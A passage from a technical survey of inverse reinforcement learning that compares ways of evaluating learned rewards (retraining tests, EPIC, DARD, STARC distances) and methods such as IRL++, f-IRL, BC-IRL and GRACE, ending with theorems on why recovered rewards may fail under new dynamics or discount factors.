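A fresh agent can score badly because the reward favours the wrong behaviour or because the agent never found the behaviour that the reward favours. The agent's return under the learned reward helps to tell which happened. In the corridor, the agent that goes left has a true return of zero but earns 13.5 under the learned reward. The learner policy earns only 9.5, so the agent's training worked and the reward is wrong. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 also has a true return of zero, but it earns only 2.5 under the learned reward. This is less than the learner policy earns, so the agent failed to optimise the reward, and its low true return is not evidence against the reward.

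Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used this comparison in an early retraining test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They learned rewards for nine video games from simulated preferences, with demonstrations to help the agent, then froze the reward from the best run of each game and trained new agents on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward was still changing, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the return under the learned reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, which suggests that the learned reward was wrong.

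Ibarz and colleagues found such persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. While the reward was still being updated, the labeller saw an exploit as soon as it became common and marked it as bad, and the next update removed it. When the reward is learned from demonstrations, comparing the learner with the expert corrects exploits in the same way. Freezing the reward ends these corrections just as a new agent begins to explore states that the old learner had stopped visiting.

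Another useful control is to train agents on the true reward with the same algorithm and number of steps. If they fail too, the task is too hard for the algorithm. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, agents trained on the true reward succeeded, as did agents trained on rewards learned from preferences, so the algorithm could solve the maze. The AIRL rewards might still have been unusually hard to optimise.

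A learned reward can beat the true one in a retraining test without being more accurate, so the control, trained on the true reward, does not set an upper limit. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Agents trained on the true reward scored 9.6. Adding potential shaping, which only made the reward easier to learn from, raised the score to 12.0.

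### Correlation, classification and inspection

A retraining test requires a full policy search for every seed, so researchers often use cheaper checks that compare or inspect rewards directly.

The simplest measure is the correlation between learned and true rewards, which depends on the states included. In the corridor, one of the expert's ten moves ends in cell 4 and nine end in cell 5. The correlation over these moves is exactly 1, but it is 0.34 if all five cells count equally. The demonstrations, which are the easiest data to get, therefore make the learned reward look most accurate.

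A good reward can also correlate poorly with the true reward. In the bouncing-balls task, the shaped version of the true reward trained better agents, but its correlation with the true reward was only about 0.18 on data from random actions. A high correlation may not predict success either, as Loop-Free IRL's maze results showed.

*Trajectory classification* takes pairs of runs that were not used in training and counts how often the learned reward gives the better run the higher return. Shaping does much less harm here because it mostly cancels out over a whole run. In the corridor, the learned reward correctly gives the expert's run a higher return (9.5) than a run that moves between cells 3 and 4 (2.5). It would rank every such pair correctly, so the test would reveal the error only if some run went to cell 1.

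Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why this is a general weakness. A test set measures a reward's accuracy only on the test data, but optimising the reward changes which states the agent visits. McKinney and colleagues cite an example from language models in which a learned reward predicted human preferences less accurately among responses it scored higher, which are the responses that training pushes a model towards.

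When no true reward is available for comparison, researchers can still examine the reward network. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward networks on images labelled with the true reward, then measured how much each pixel affected the output. In one small grid, the goal appeared in one of two corners, and the agent received a reward of 1 for covering it. The network's output depended mainly on the image after each move and hardly at all on the image before it. This suggested that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, a shortcut that works because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

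Tests on edited images confirmed this. The output was close to 1 when the goal was removed, even though the agent had not reached a goal. It was close to 0 when there were goals in both corners and the agent stood on one, because the other was still visible.

In a grid that always has two goals, agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal was still better than not reaching one. Inspection had correctly identified how the network worked, but it would have led one to expect the reward to fail in this grid. Michaud and colleagues point out that the shortcut would be disastrous in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, since the agent would learn to seek out that object.

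The same happened in Seaquest, a submarine game, where the reward network relied mainly on the score display. Removing the display made the network's output much noisier, but agents trained on that output still scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746 respectively.

### EPIC and other distances between rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores differences due to shaping and scale. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

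C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, every reward for leaving s falls by 1, and so does their average. Subtracting the average therefore cancels the change. The adjustment for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts.

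EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The corridor's rewards depend only on the cell that the agent enters, so standardising them only subtracts a constant. The distance between the learned and the true reward is 0.57 when the five cells are covered equally, but 0 when the coverage comes from the expert's run alone. EPIC corrects for shaping, but like plain correlation, it cannot detect differences between rewards in states missing from the data.

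Gleave and colleagues tested this weakness with a reward they call Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the maze wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for Mirage and four learned rewards, for data from random actions, an expert and a mixture of both. Regression here means training a network directly on true reward values.

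| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixed data | Fresh agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, EPIC distance predicts which ones can train a fresh agent, whichever data is used to compute it. The large distances for AIRL also make it more likely that its rewards were wrong, and not just hard to optimise. But on expert data, EPIC can't distinguish Mirage from the true reward, and on random data, Mirage has a smaller distance than any learned reward. Only the mixture of expert and random data reveals the error, because the expert actions get the agent round the wall and the random actions take it off the direct path.

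EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If one follows the optimal policy for the learned reward instead of the true one, the loss in true return is at most

16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × the EPIC distance

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage data. In the corridor, the optimal policy for the learned reward enters cell 1. If the data come from the expert's run, no K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply. With perfect coverage, K is 1, but for γ = 0.99 the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is still 1,600. The guarantee is therefore informative only for very small distances.

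EPIC covers every conceivable transition by drawing states independently, so its averages include impossible moves, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward isn't trained on these moves, so its values for them are arbitrary. In a simulated arm-reaching task, Wulfe and colleagues used data from random actions and found an EPIC distance of 0.182 for a reward learned by regression and 0.165 for one learned from preferences. Agents trained on these rewards scored 82.3 and 32.8 respectively, so the reward with the smaller distance led to much worse performance.

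Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to keep the averages close to moves that can happen. It ranked the two rewards correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064. DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with short time steps, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

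Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC can also be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically. Their family of distances, STARC, takes the dynamics into account and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss. When the distance is large, some policy change that raises the return under one reward substantially lowers it under the other.

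Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between the distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. The proofs require finitely many states and actions, and estimates in larger problems can be rough. In the arm-reaching task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the exact value is 0. The estimated distance to the negated reward was 1.71, so the shaped reward was still correctly ranked as closer.

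None of these distances measures how hard a reward is to optimise. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two rewards on a grid, one that is zero except at the goal and another that gives feedback at every step. The second is a shaped and rescaled version of the first, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. But in a large maze, a fresh agent might learn quickly from the second and never find the goal with the first.

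## Changes to training that make the reward reusable

A fresh agent can fail because the frozen reward favours the wrong behaviour, or because the reward is right but gives too little guidance. *EvIL* proposes a remedy for each. The first, IRL++, changes the training loop so that the reward also works for agents trained from scratch. The second adds a shaping term that helps those agents learn faster.

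The baseline was an improved version of GAIL, trained on 100 expert trajectories for each simulated robot, with a discriminator that received only states. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did badly even in the original environment. In Ant they ended with negative returns, and in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid they stopped improving below the expert's level. Longer training might not have helped, since *EvIL* suggests that the agents may have been stuck in local optima.

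A learned reward may fail to train a new agent partly because the discriminator forgets. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, point out that the discriminator has a new task in every round, because it must tell the expert from the latest policy. A neural network that learns a new task can abruptly lose what it learned on earlier ones. The final discriminator can therefore separate the expert from policies like the last few, but it may give wrong rewards for the random behaviour that every new agent starts with.

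### Buffers, ensembles and resets

IRL++ keeps a *policy buffer* of every trajectory the learner has produced, and each reward update uses all of them instead of only those from the latest policy. As in guided cost learning, the old trajectories let later updates correct errors in states that the current policy no longer visits. Old trajectories lose weight as the buffer grows. The *EvIL* loop ran for 2,441 rounds, so by the end its first 100 rounds made up only about 4% of the history.

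Other methods also reuse earlier stages of training. Luo and colleagues keep old discriminators instead of old trajectories, and use an ensemble of them as the reward. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, replay past trajectories and take the final reward from an earlier round, because the last round's reward may have overfitted. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the buffer idea to language models.

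A buffer cannot help with states that no learner visited, so IRL++ trains five discriminators and averages their outputs, much as McKinney and colleagues did for rewards learned from preferences. Each discriminator learns from a different learner policy, so their training data covers different parts of the environment and they are less likely to share errors.

IRL++ also occasionally replaces the learner with a newly initialised policy (a *policy reset*). A reset works like a short retraining test inside the loop. If the new policy finds a state where the reward is too high, the next reward updates can still correct the error.

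Resets place the loop between nested and interleaved training. A nested loop with cold starts in effect resets the policy every round, while an ordinary interleaved loop never does. In IRL++, the probability of a reset falls linearly during training. If it fell from 2% to zero over 2,441 rounds, there would be about 24 resets, 18 of them in the first half. The reward would have to guide many new policies early on, and later a single policy would have time to match the expert. However, IRL++ updates the reward again before a new policy has finished training, so it lacks the nested loop's guarantee.

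The table shows how much the changes contributed in Ant, measured by the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in states the learner visited.

| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard loop with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard loop with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| IRL++ without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
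| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Resets matter most, and with five learners they alone raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63. The other changes add little to that. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the standard loop's problem was not a lack of capacity. These figures cover only states the learner visited, so the retraining test is better evidence. New agents trained on IRL++ rewards did much better than agents trained on the baseline's, although they learned slowly in Walker and Ant.

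### An evolved shaping term

Potential shaping can speed up this slow learning, but the loop does not favour well-shaped rewards. Shaping changes the expert's and the learner's returns by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference that the reward player maximises. *EvIL* therefore learns a potential Φ after the loop ends.

At each step of a run except the last, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward, without discounting, where Φ is the potential of a state. At the last step, the added term is the potential of the first state minus that of the last. These terms sum to zero over any run, so they change the timing of the reward but not the return of any policy, and the best policy stays the best.

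The optimal value function would be an ideal potential for shaping, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. The expert's critic approximates that function, but probably only in the states that a good policy visits, and a new agent visits other states at first. In experiments, shaping with the critic slowed learning in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid and helped only in Ant.

*EvIL* instead searches for a potential that makes training fast. It uses evolution strategies, an optimisation method that works by trying out random variations and so doesn't need to differentiate through a whole training run. Each generation has four steps:

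1. Make 64 copies of the potential network and add different random noise εᵢ to the parameters of each.
2. Train a new agent with each copy, and record its return under the recovered reward after every policy update.
3. Score each copy by the area under this learning curve, AUCᵢ.
4. Move the original parameters θ towards the noise that gave high scores:

θ ← θ + (α/64σ) Σᵢ AUCᵢ εᵢ

Here α is the step size and σ is the scale of the noise. The area is larger when an agent improves early. Suppose training lasts 100 updates and two agents' returns rise steadily from 0 to 100, then stay there. The agent that takes 20 updates to reach 100 gets an area of 9,000, and the one that takes 50 gets 7,500. Since shaping adds nothing to the return, a potential can score well only by making agents learn faster or better. But the score depends on the recovered reward, so if that reward is higher for the wrong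 behaviour, the evolved potential will help agents learn that behaviour sooner.

With the evolved potential, new agents matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant they scored thousands of points more than with the baseline reward. But evolving the potential over 300 generations of 64 agents requires 19,200 training runs. To save time, the runs for Hopper and Walker covered only the first 20% of training, equivalent to 3,840 full runs. The paper's list of settings gives 600 generations, which would double these figures. So many runs make sense only if they can use a simulator that takes fewer resources than the real environment, as *EvIL* acknowledges.

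The real environment will differ from the simulator, so the researchers also trained new agents in changed environments. In one test, a random action replaced the agent's choice 5% of the time. In another, they sampled ten bodies for each robot, with different limb lengths and joint ranges. The length of Hopper's foot varied by up to 10% from its middle value, and the size of Ant's leg segments by up to about 38%. Agents with the shaped reward did best in both tests, followed by those with the unshaped IRL++ reward and then behavioural clones, whose performance fell most with the new bodies. The changes were moderate, and the comparison did not include rewards from other inverse reinforcement learning methods.

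### f-IRL separates the reward from the discriminator

In GAIL the discriminator's output is the reward, so any information the discriminator loses is lost from the reward too. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps a separate reward network and uses the discriminator only to work out how to update that network.

Their goal is a reward whose soft-optimal policy visits each state as often as the expert does. Let u(s) be the expert's frequency in state s divided by the learner's, which the discriminator supplies as D/(1 − D). There are several ways to measure the mismatch between the two distributions. For forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, the reward parameters move in the direction

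(1/αT) cov(Σₜ u(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ))

where T is the length of a run, α is the weight of the entropy bonus and the covariance is over the learner's runs. If a run passes through many states that the learner visits too rarely, the update tends to raise the reward of every state on that run.

If each action in the two-action example leads to its own final state and the learner picks both equally often, the ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With α = 1, the covariances are 0.40 and −0.40, the same first update as in the maximum-entropy loop. Once the learner matches the expert, both ratios are 1 and both covariances are zero. A flat discriminator therefore stops the updates and leaves the reward unchanged, whereas in GAIL it makes the reward flat.

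The formula assumes that the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, but Ni and colleagues warm-start the policy and critic and train them for only ten episodes per reward update. They also mix expert trajectories into the covariance to speed up learning, which biases the update until the learner matches the expert. The tested method therefore has no guarantee, but agents trained from scratch on rewards it learned from one demonstration reached 93% of the expert's return in Hopper, 88% in Walker, 102% in Half-Cheetah and 82% in Ant.

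The new gradient is probably not why retraining worked, since rewards from an ordinary maximum-entropy loop with the same reward network and warm start gave 93%, 92%, 96% and 79%. Both methods build up the reward in a separate network through many small updates, which the baseline in *EvIL* did not do. That could explain why one group found retraining easy and the other found it failed, but so could the different algorithms the two groups used to train their agents. Transfer was harder for both methods. On an ant with two disabled legs, the f-IRL reward gave a score of 141 and the maximum-entropy reward 146, compared with 316 for the true reward.

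Ni and colleagues also used a recovered reward as a potential. In their experiment, an agent starts in one corner of a room. The opposite corner gives a reward of 1, and the other two give 0.1. Without shaping, the agent always ended up at a corner with the smaller reward. They then learned a reward whose soft-optimal policy visits the whole room evenly. This reward was higher further from the start, and using it as a potential helped agents reach the better corner. The method takes much less computation than evolving a potential, but someone has to know which states the agent should visit.

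### BC-IRL and unseen starts and goals

A reward that passes the retraining test can still fail when the agent starts somewhere new. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods overfit to the demonstrated states. These methods raise the reward where the expert goes and lower it where the learner goes instead. This separates the expert from the learner, but it does not make the reward increase towards the goal elsewhere in the environment.

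In one BC-IRL experiment, a point had to move across a plane to a goal in the centre, and the four demonstrations started from the four corners. AIRL learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. The BC-IRL reward increased towards the goal from every direction.

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy that results from training on it. Each round has three steps:

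1. Update the policy once on the current reward.
2. Measure the average squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's in the demonstrated states.
3. Work out how this error depends on the reward parameters ψ, and change them to reduce it.

If L is the error and θ′ the updated policy parameters, step 3 uses the chain rule:

dL/dψ = dL/dθ′ × dθ′/dψ

The second factor depends on the states the learner visited during the policy update, so the reward has to be useful in those states as well as along the demonstrations.

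Because BC-IRL warm-starts the policy, the gradient measures how the reward affects one update of a partly trained policy, not a fresh agent's whole training run. This matters in the two-action example, where p is the probability of action a. Without an entropy bonus, a policy-gradient step is proportional to p(1 − p) times the reward gap. The policy can stay at the expert's 90% only if this step is zero, which requires equal rewards for both actions. If the expert always picks a, p(1 − p) approaches zero and the reward gap can remain. The method is therefore better suited to experts who act consistently.

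In the point task, Szot and colleagues trained new agents from starting positions away from the demonstrations. The average final squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with the BC-IRL reward, 0.36 with exactly computed maximum-entropy rewards, 0.53 with AIRL and 1.04 with f-IRL. From the original starting positions, the f-IRL and AIRL rewards both gave 0.08. Agents with the AIRL reward also reached 0.08 from the new positions when trained for three times as long. The AIRL reward peaked near the goal but provided little guidance towards it.

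In a harder task, a robot arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The goals in the 100 demonstrations were in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the new goals came from larger cubes. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Side of the new cube | Fresh agent, BC-IRL reward | Fresh agent, AIRL reward | BC-IRL learner policy | Behavioural clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100 | 96 | 94 | 86 |
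| 40 cm | 100 | 94 | 70 | 56 |
| 55 cm | 76 | 34 | 48 | 35 |

Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the original one, so almost all of its goals are new. In that cube, a fresh agent trained on the BC-IRL reward did much better than the old learner policy, which is the advantage rewards are supposed to have over policies. The AIRL reward had no such advantage over AIRL's own learner policy, which reached 38%. When the new goals excluded the original cube, the results were similar, at 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL.

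BC-IRL was less successful when an obstacle blocked the point's path to the goal. Its learner policy finished at a squared distance of 0.08, but fresh agents trained on its reward averaged 0.62 from the original starting positions and 0.79 from new ones, with large differences between the three seeds. Agents trained on the f-IRL reward averaged 0.61 from the original positions and 1.53 from the new ones. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal worked better than the BC-IRL reward. In this task, judging the reward by single policy updates did not make it reliable for retraining.

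A discriminator can also overfit to the surroundings instead of the expert's path. Sestini and colleagues studied games with randomly generated levels. If the demonstrations come from 40 levels and the learner plays on others, the discriminator can recognise the expert's levels, for example by counting objects, and ignore behaviour. They therefore trained the learner only on the 40 levels from the demonstrations. In a grid game with random rooms, starting positions and goals, new agents trained on the finished reward came close to expert performance across the full range of levels. When the learner trained on all levels, still with 40 demonstrations, the reward was too poor to train a good agent.

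### GRACE writes the reward as a program

Nobody can read a neural network's parameters to check what it rewards. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write the reward as a Python program instead:

1. The language model receives expert and random trajectories and writes a set of candidate programs.
2. A version of AIRL's discriminator loss scores each program by how well it separates expert states from the others.
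3. The model receives the code of high-scoring programs, together with states that they scored wrongly, and writes improved versions. The best programs survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 generations.
4. Optionally, a policy trains on the best program for a limited number of steps. Its runs join the negative examples, and the search continues.

For four simulated robots, Sapora and colleagues carried out step 4 ten times. They skipped it in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, and in tasks with the clock app on an Android phone. In those tasks, the search used no runs from trained policies, but policies sometimes trained on the reward before it was finished. When a program separated the examples well but agents learned poorly from it, the language model reshaped it to rise steadily along the expert's trajectories. In a BabyAI task with two doors, for example,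 agents got stuck with an early version of the reward and performed much better after it was reshaped. The scores are therefore weaker evidence than a retraining test on a reward that no agent had tried before. The policies also did not start with random parameters. In BabyAI, each began as a small pretrained vision-language model, which then trained on the reward for 10 million steps.

With 8 expert trajectories per task, policies trained on GRACE rewards succeeded in 100% of attempts at opening two doors in order, compared with 37% for GAIL with 2,000 trajectories. When a single reward program covered all the tasks, the success rate was 92%, close to the 95% for the true reward. In a few tasks, policies trained with the program did better than those trained with the true reward, because the program also rewarded progress and the true reward rewards only success.

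Results were weaker on three new tasks, which the language model cannot have seen in its training data. In one, the agent had to open the door that matched a key's colour. It succeeded in 35% of attempts with the GRACE reward and in 79% with the true reward. In the other two, agents rarely or never succeeded even with the true reward, so these tasks are a poor test of GRACE.

When a reward is written as a program, its incentives can be checked by hand. One published example gives a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d) per step, where d is the distance to the target. An agent that waits beside the target without facing it receives 0.5 per step, or at most 50 in a run of 100 steps, so it does better to turn and finish. This check is useful because GRACE's progress rewards need not be potential shaping and could change the best behaviour. Some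 programs contained errors. For the two-door task, the model often wrote rewards that ignored the order of the doors, and for a sorting task it sometimes wrote rewards for picking up and dropping the objects regardless of where they landed. A negative example that shows the mistake can fix such errors.

GRACE is less suited to states that are hard to describe in code, such as camera images. It also did less well in Humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. The reward from the better of two language models led to a score of 5,921, compared with 6,455 for the true reward and 6,521 for GAIL with 200 trajectories. In Ant, the same model's reward led to a score of 6,085, above GAIL's 5,521 and close to the true reward's 6,239.

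### Assumptions and extra computation

| Method | Main assumption | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| IRL++ | New policies can safely fail after each reset | Five learners and five discriminators, plus relearning after resets |
| Evolved shaping | A cheap simulator resembles the target environment | 19,200 partial training runs |
| f-IRL | The true reward depends only on the state | A discriminator in addition to the reward network |
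| BC-IRL | The demonstrations include actions, and the policy update is differentiable in the reward | Differentiation through every policy update |
| GRACE | A program can interpret the state | About 2,000 language-model calls per robot task, plus any policy training before the reward is final |

f-IRL's separate reward network and IRL++'s resets are the easiest changes to try for someone who already runs an interleaved loop. Both methods can learn from recordings without actions, such as videos from which one can extract the states. BC-IRL needs the actions, and it cannot use algorithms such as soft actor-critic, in which the reward affects the policy only through a critic.

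In the experiments, all of these methods learned state-only rewards. That restriction is not enough to make a reward reusable, because the baseline that failed the retraining test in *EvIL* also used a state-only reward.

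## Why a reward that fits one environment can fail in another

Buffers, resets and ensembles reduce errors that a fresh agent would run into in the original environment. Better training cannot guarantee that a reward will transfer, though, because many different rewards explain the same expert perfectly. These rewards all lead to the same behaviour in the original environment, but they can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

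### All the rewards that fit one expert

For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v is the soft value function. The demonstrations reveal π, but nobody observes v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that v can be any function of the state, and that each choice gives exactly one reward that fits the expert.

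To see why, we can choose any v, compute r from the formula, and try Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) as the action values. The action probabilities sum to one, so the log-sum-exp of Q over actions is v(s). Therefore v satisfies the equation for soft values under r. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the soft value function of r, and the soft-optimal policy, exp(Q − v), is the expert's π.

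With n states and k actions, a reward table has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state. That leaves n free numbers, the value of v in each state. In the small maze, the robot can take four actions in each of five cells, so the expert's policy fixes 15 of the reward table's 20 dimensions and leaves five free.

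This freedom is the same potential shaping that IQ-Learn leaves undetermined. Two choices v₁ and v₂ give rewards that differ by shaping with the potential v₂ − v₁, averaged over the next state. This average uses the old dynamics, so the potentials stop cancelling when an action leads to different states in the new environment. The same happens with a wrong offset in Loop-Free IRL.

More demonstrations give a better estimate of π, obtained by counting how often the expert takes each action, but they don't narrow the choice of v. Kang traces this result to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for a model of repeated choices used in economics.

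Economists usually resolve this ambiguity with an *anchor action*, one action in each state whose reward they already know. In the bus-engine problem, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known price. Only one value per state is missing, so knowing the anchor's reward in each state determines the rest. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true in the original environment, where any value for the anchor reproduces the expert's behaviour. For transfer, however, the anchor's reward has to be correct, because a wrong value gives a wrong v.

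### Swapping two actions

In state S, action x leads to G and action y leads to E. The agent then takes one final step, which earns a reward of 1 in G and 0 in E, and the run ends. Rewards are not discounted, which causes no difficulty in such short runs. A soft-optimal expert chooses x 73% of the time.

The table shows three rewards that fit this expert perfectly, and the action a reward-maximising agent would choose in S under each. In the swapped environment, x leads to E and y leads to G. In the leaky environment, the actions work as in the original, except that y leads to G 1% of the time.

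| Reward | x in S | y in S | Step in G | Step in E | Original | Swapped | Leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x | y | x |
| Advantage | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | x | x | x |
| Exaggerated | −200 | 0 | 201 | 0 | x | y | y |

An agent trained on the advantage reward learns the right policy in the original environment. After the swap, this reward is still higher for x, which now leads to E, so the agent earns a true return of 0. The true reward depends on whether the agent reaches G or E, so an agent trained on it switches to y and earns 1.

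The exaggerated reward leads the agent to the right choice after the swap but to the wrong one after the much smaller change. In the original environment, x earns −200 + 201 = 1 and y earns 0, the same returns as under the true reward. In the leaky environment, y earns 1% of 201, or 2.01, which is more than x's 1, so the agent chooses y and gets a true return of 0.01 instead of 1.

Let d be the amount by which a recovered reward favours the final step in G over the one in E. Every reward that fits the expert makes x better than y by 1 in the original environment. After the swap, x is better by 1 − 2d, so the agent correctly chooses y only if d is above 0.5. The expert has only one available action in G and in E, so the demonstrations contain no information about d.

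A penalty on large rewards, like IQ-Learn's, would rule out the exaggerated reward. But of the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest sum of squares gives 0.25 for x and for the step in G, and −0.25 for y and for the step in E. For this reward, d is 0.5, so after the swap the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

### How the error depends on the change

The same calculation works in any environment. Let e(s) be the difference between the v of the recovered reward and the v of the true one. In the original environment, the error in the recovered reward is pure shaping. In the new environment, part of it is still shaping and does no harm. The agent behaves as if its reward were the true reward plus

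γ(E_new[e(s′)] − E_old[e(s′)])

where the two averages are over the next state under the new and the old dynamics. The extra term is zero for any action that still leads to the same states with the same probabilities. It is also zero if e is the same in all the states that the action can lead to. Otherwise it grows with both the change in the dynamics and the differences in e, which is why a 1% leak was enough when e differed by 200 between G and E.

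Moving a wall changes the outcome of only a few moves, while disabling an ant's legs changes the outcome of almost every action, so an error in v can matter in many more cases after the second change. But a single affected action can be enough for the error to matter, as it was in the small maze.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem geometrically: demonstrations from one environment leave the reward free to vary in a set of directions specific to that environment. The recovered reward transfers to new dynamics only if the part of the reward that the demonstrations identify overlaps sufficiently with the part that matters under those dynamics. Demonstrations under a second, sufficiently different set of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity.

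### No guarantee for new dynamics

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study rewards that may also depend on the next state. These rewards have a second ambiguity besides shaping. An expert's choice of action depends only on the average reward over the possible next states, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another does not change the expert's behaviour if the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. It also allows any reward for outcomes that never occur under the old dynamics.

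One example is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right, −1 for any move that ends further left, and 0 for moves straight up or down. A second reward gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and the expert behaves identically under either. If the floor stops being slippery, all moves are straight, and the agent goes left under the second reward.

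The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. The expert may be strictly optimal or soft-optimal, or may follow any other rule that S′-redistribution doesn't affect. If the new dynamics differ from the old for even one action in one state, some rewards that fit the expert equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment.

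The proof needs only two equations for each affected action. One keeps the average reward under the old probabilities the same, and the other sets the average under the new probabilities to any chosen number. Because the two sets of probabilities differ, the equations are independent and always have a solution. The demonstrations therefore don't limit the affected action's average reward in the new environment.

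A second theorem gives the worst case, using a version of the STARC distance with a maximum of 1. Two rewards that both fit the expert's behaviour can have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment, whatever the expert does and however small the change in the dynamics.

### No guarantee for a new discount factor

Changing the discount factor can also make a learned reward fail, even if it differs from the true reward only by shaping. Suppose an agent can go straight to the end of a run for a reward of 0.5, or take a two-step detour that earns nothing. Shaping with γ = 0.9 could add 90 to the reward for the detour's first step and subtract 100 from the second. The detour is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the expert's behaviour doesn't change. With γ = 0.89, the detour is worth 90 − 89 = 1, which is more than 0.5, so the agent takes it.

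Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee, and that the distance between fitting rewards can again approach 1. The theorem covers every expert model that shaping doesn't affect. The environment need only have at least one state where the choice of action affects what happens next. Without such a state, changing the discount factor could not change which policy is best.

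Researchers often choose a discount factor for convenience, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an expert used. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.995 to improve training violates the conditions under which the recovered reward is safe to reuse.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every reward consistent with the data. A particular algorithm may still return the true reward, which is always among the candidates, or one that is close enough for the new environment. In the swapped example, any reward with d above 0.5 would work. A successful transfer experiment is therefore compatible with the theorems, but it is evidence only about the change the researchers tested.

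Restricting the candidate rewards can also make a guarantee possible. If the reward may depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution disappears, and the theorem about new dynamics no longer applies. But shaping averaged over the old dynamics remains, and it was enough to cause both failures in the table. Allowing the reward to depend only on the state can remove this shaping too, in suitable environments. If the reward is nonzero for only one transition, no two candidates differ by shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies either.

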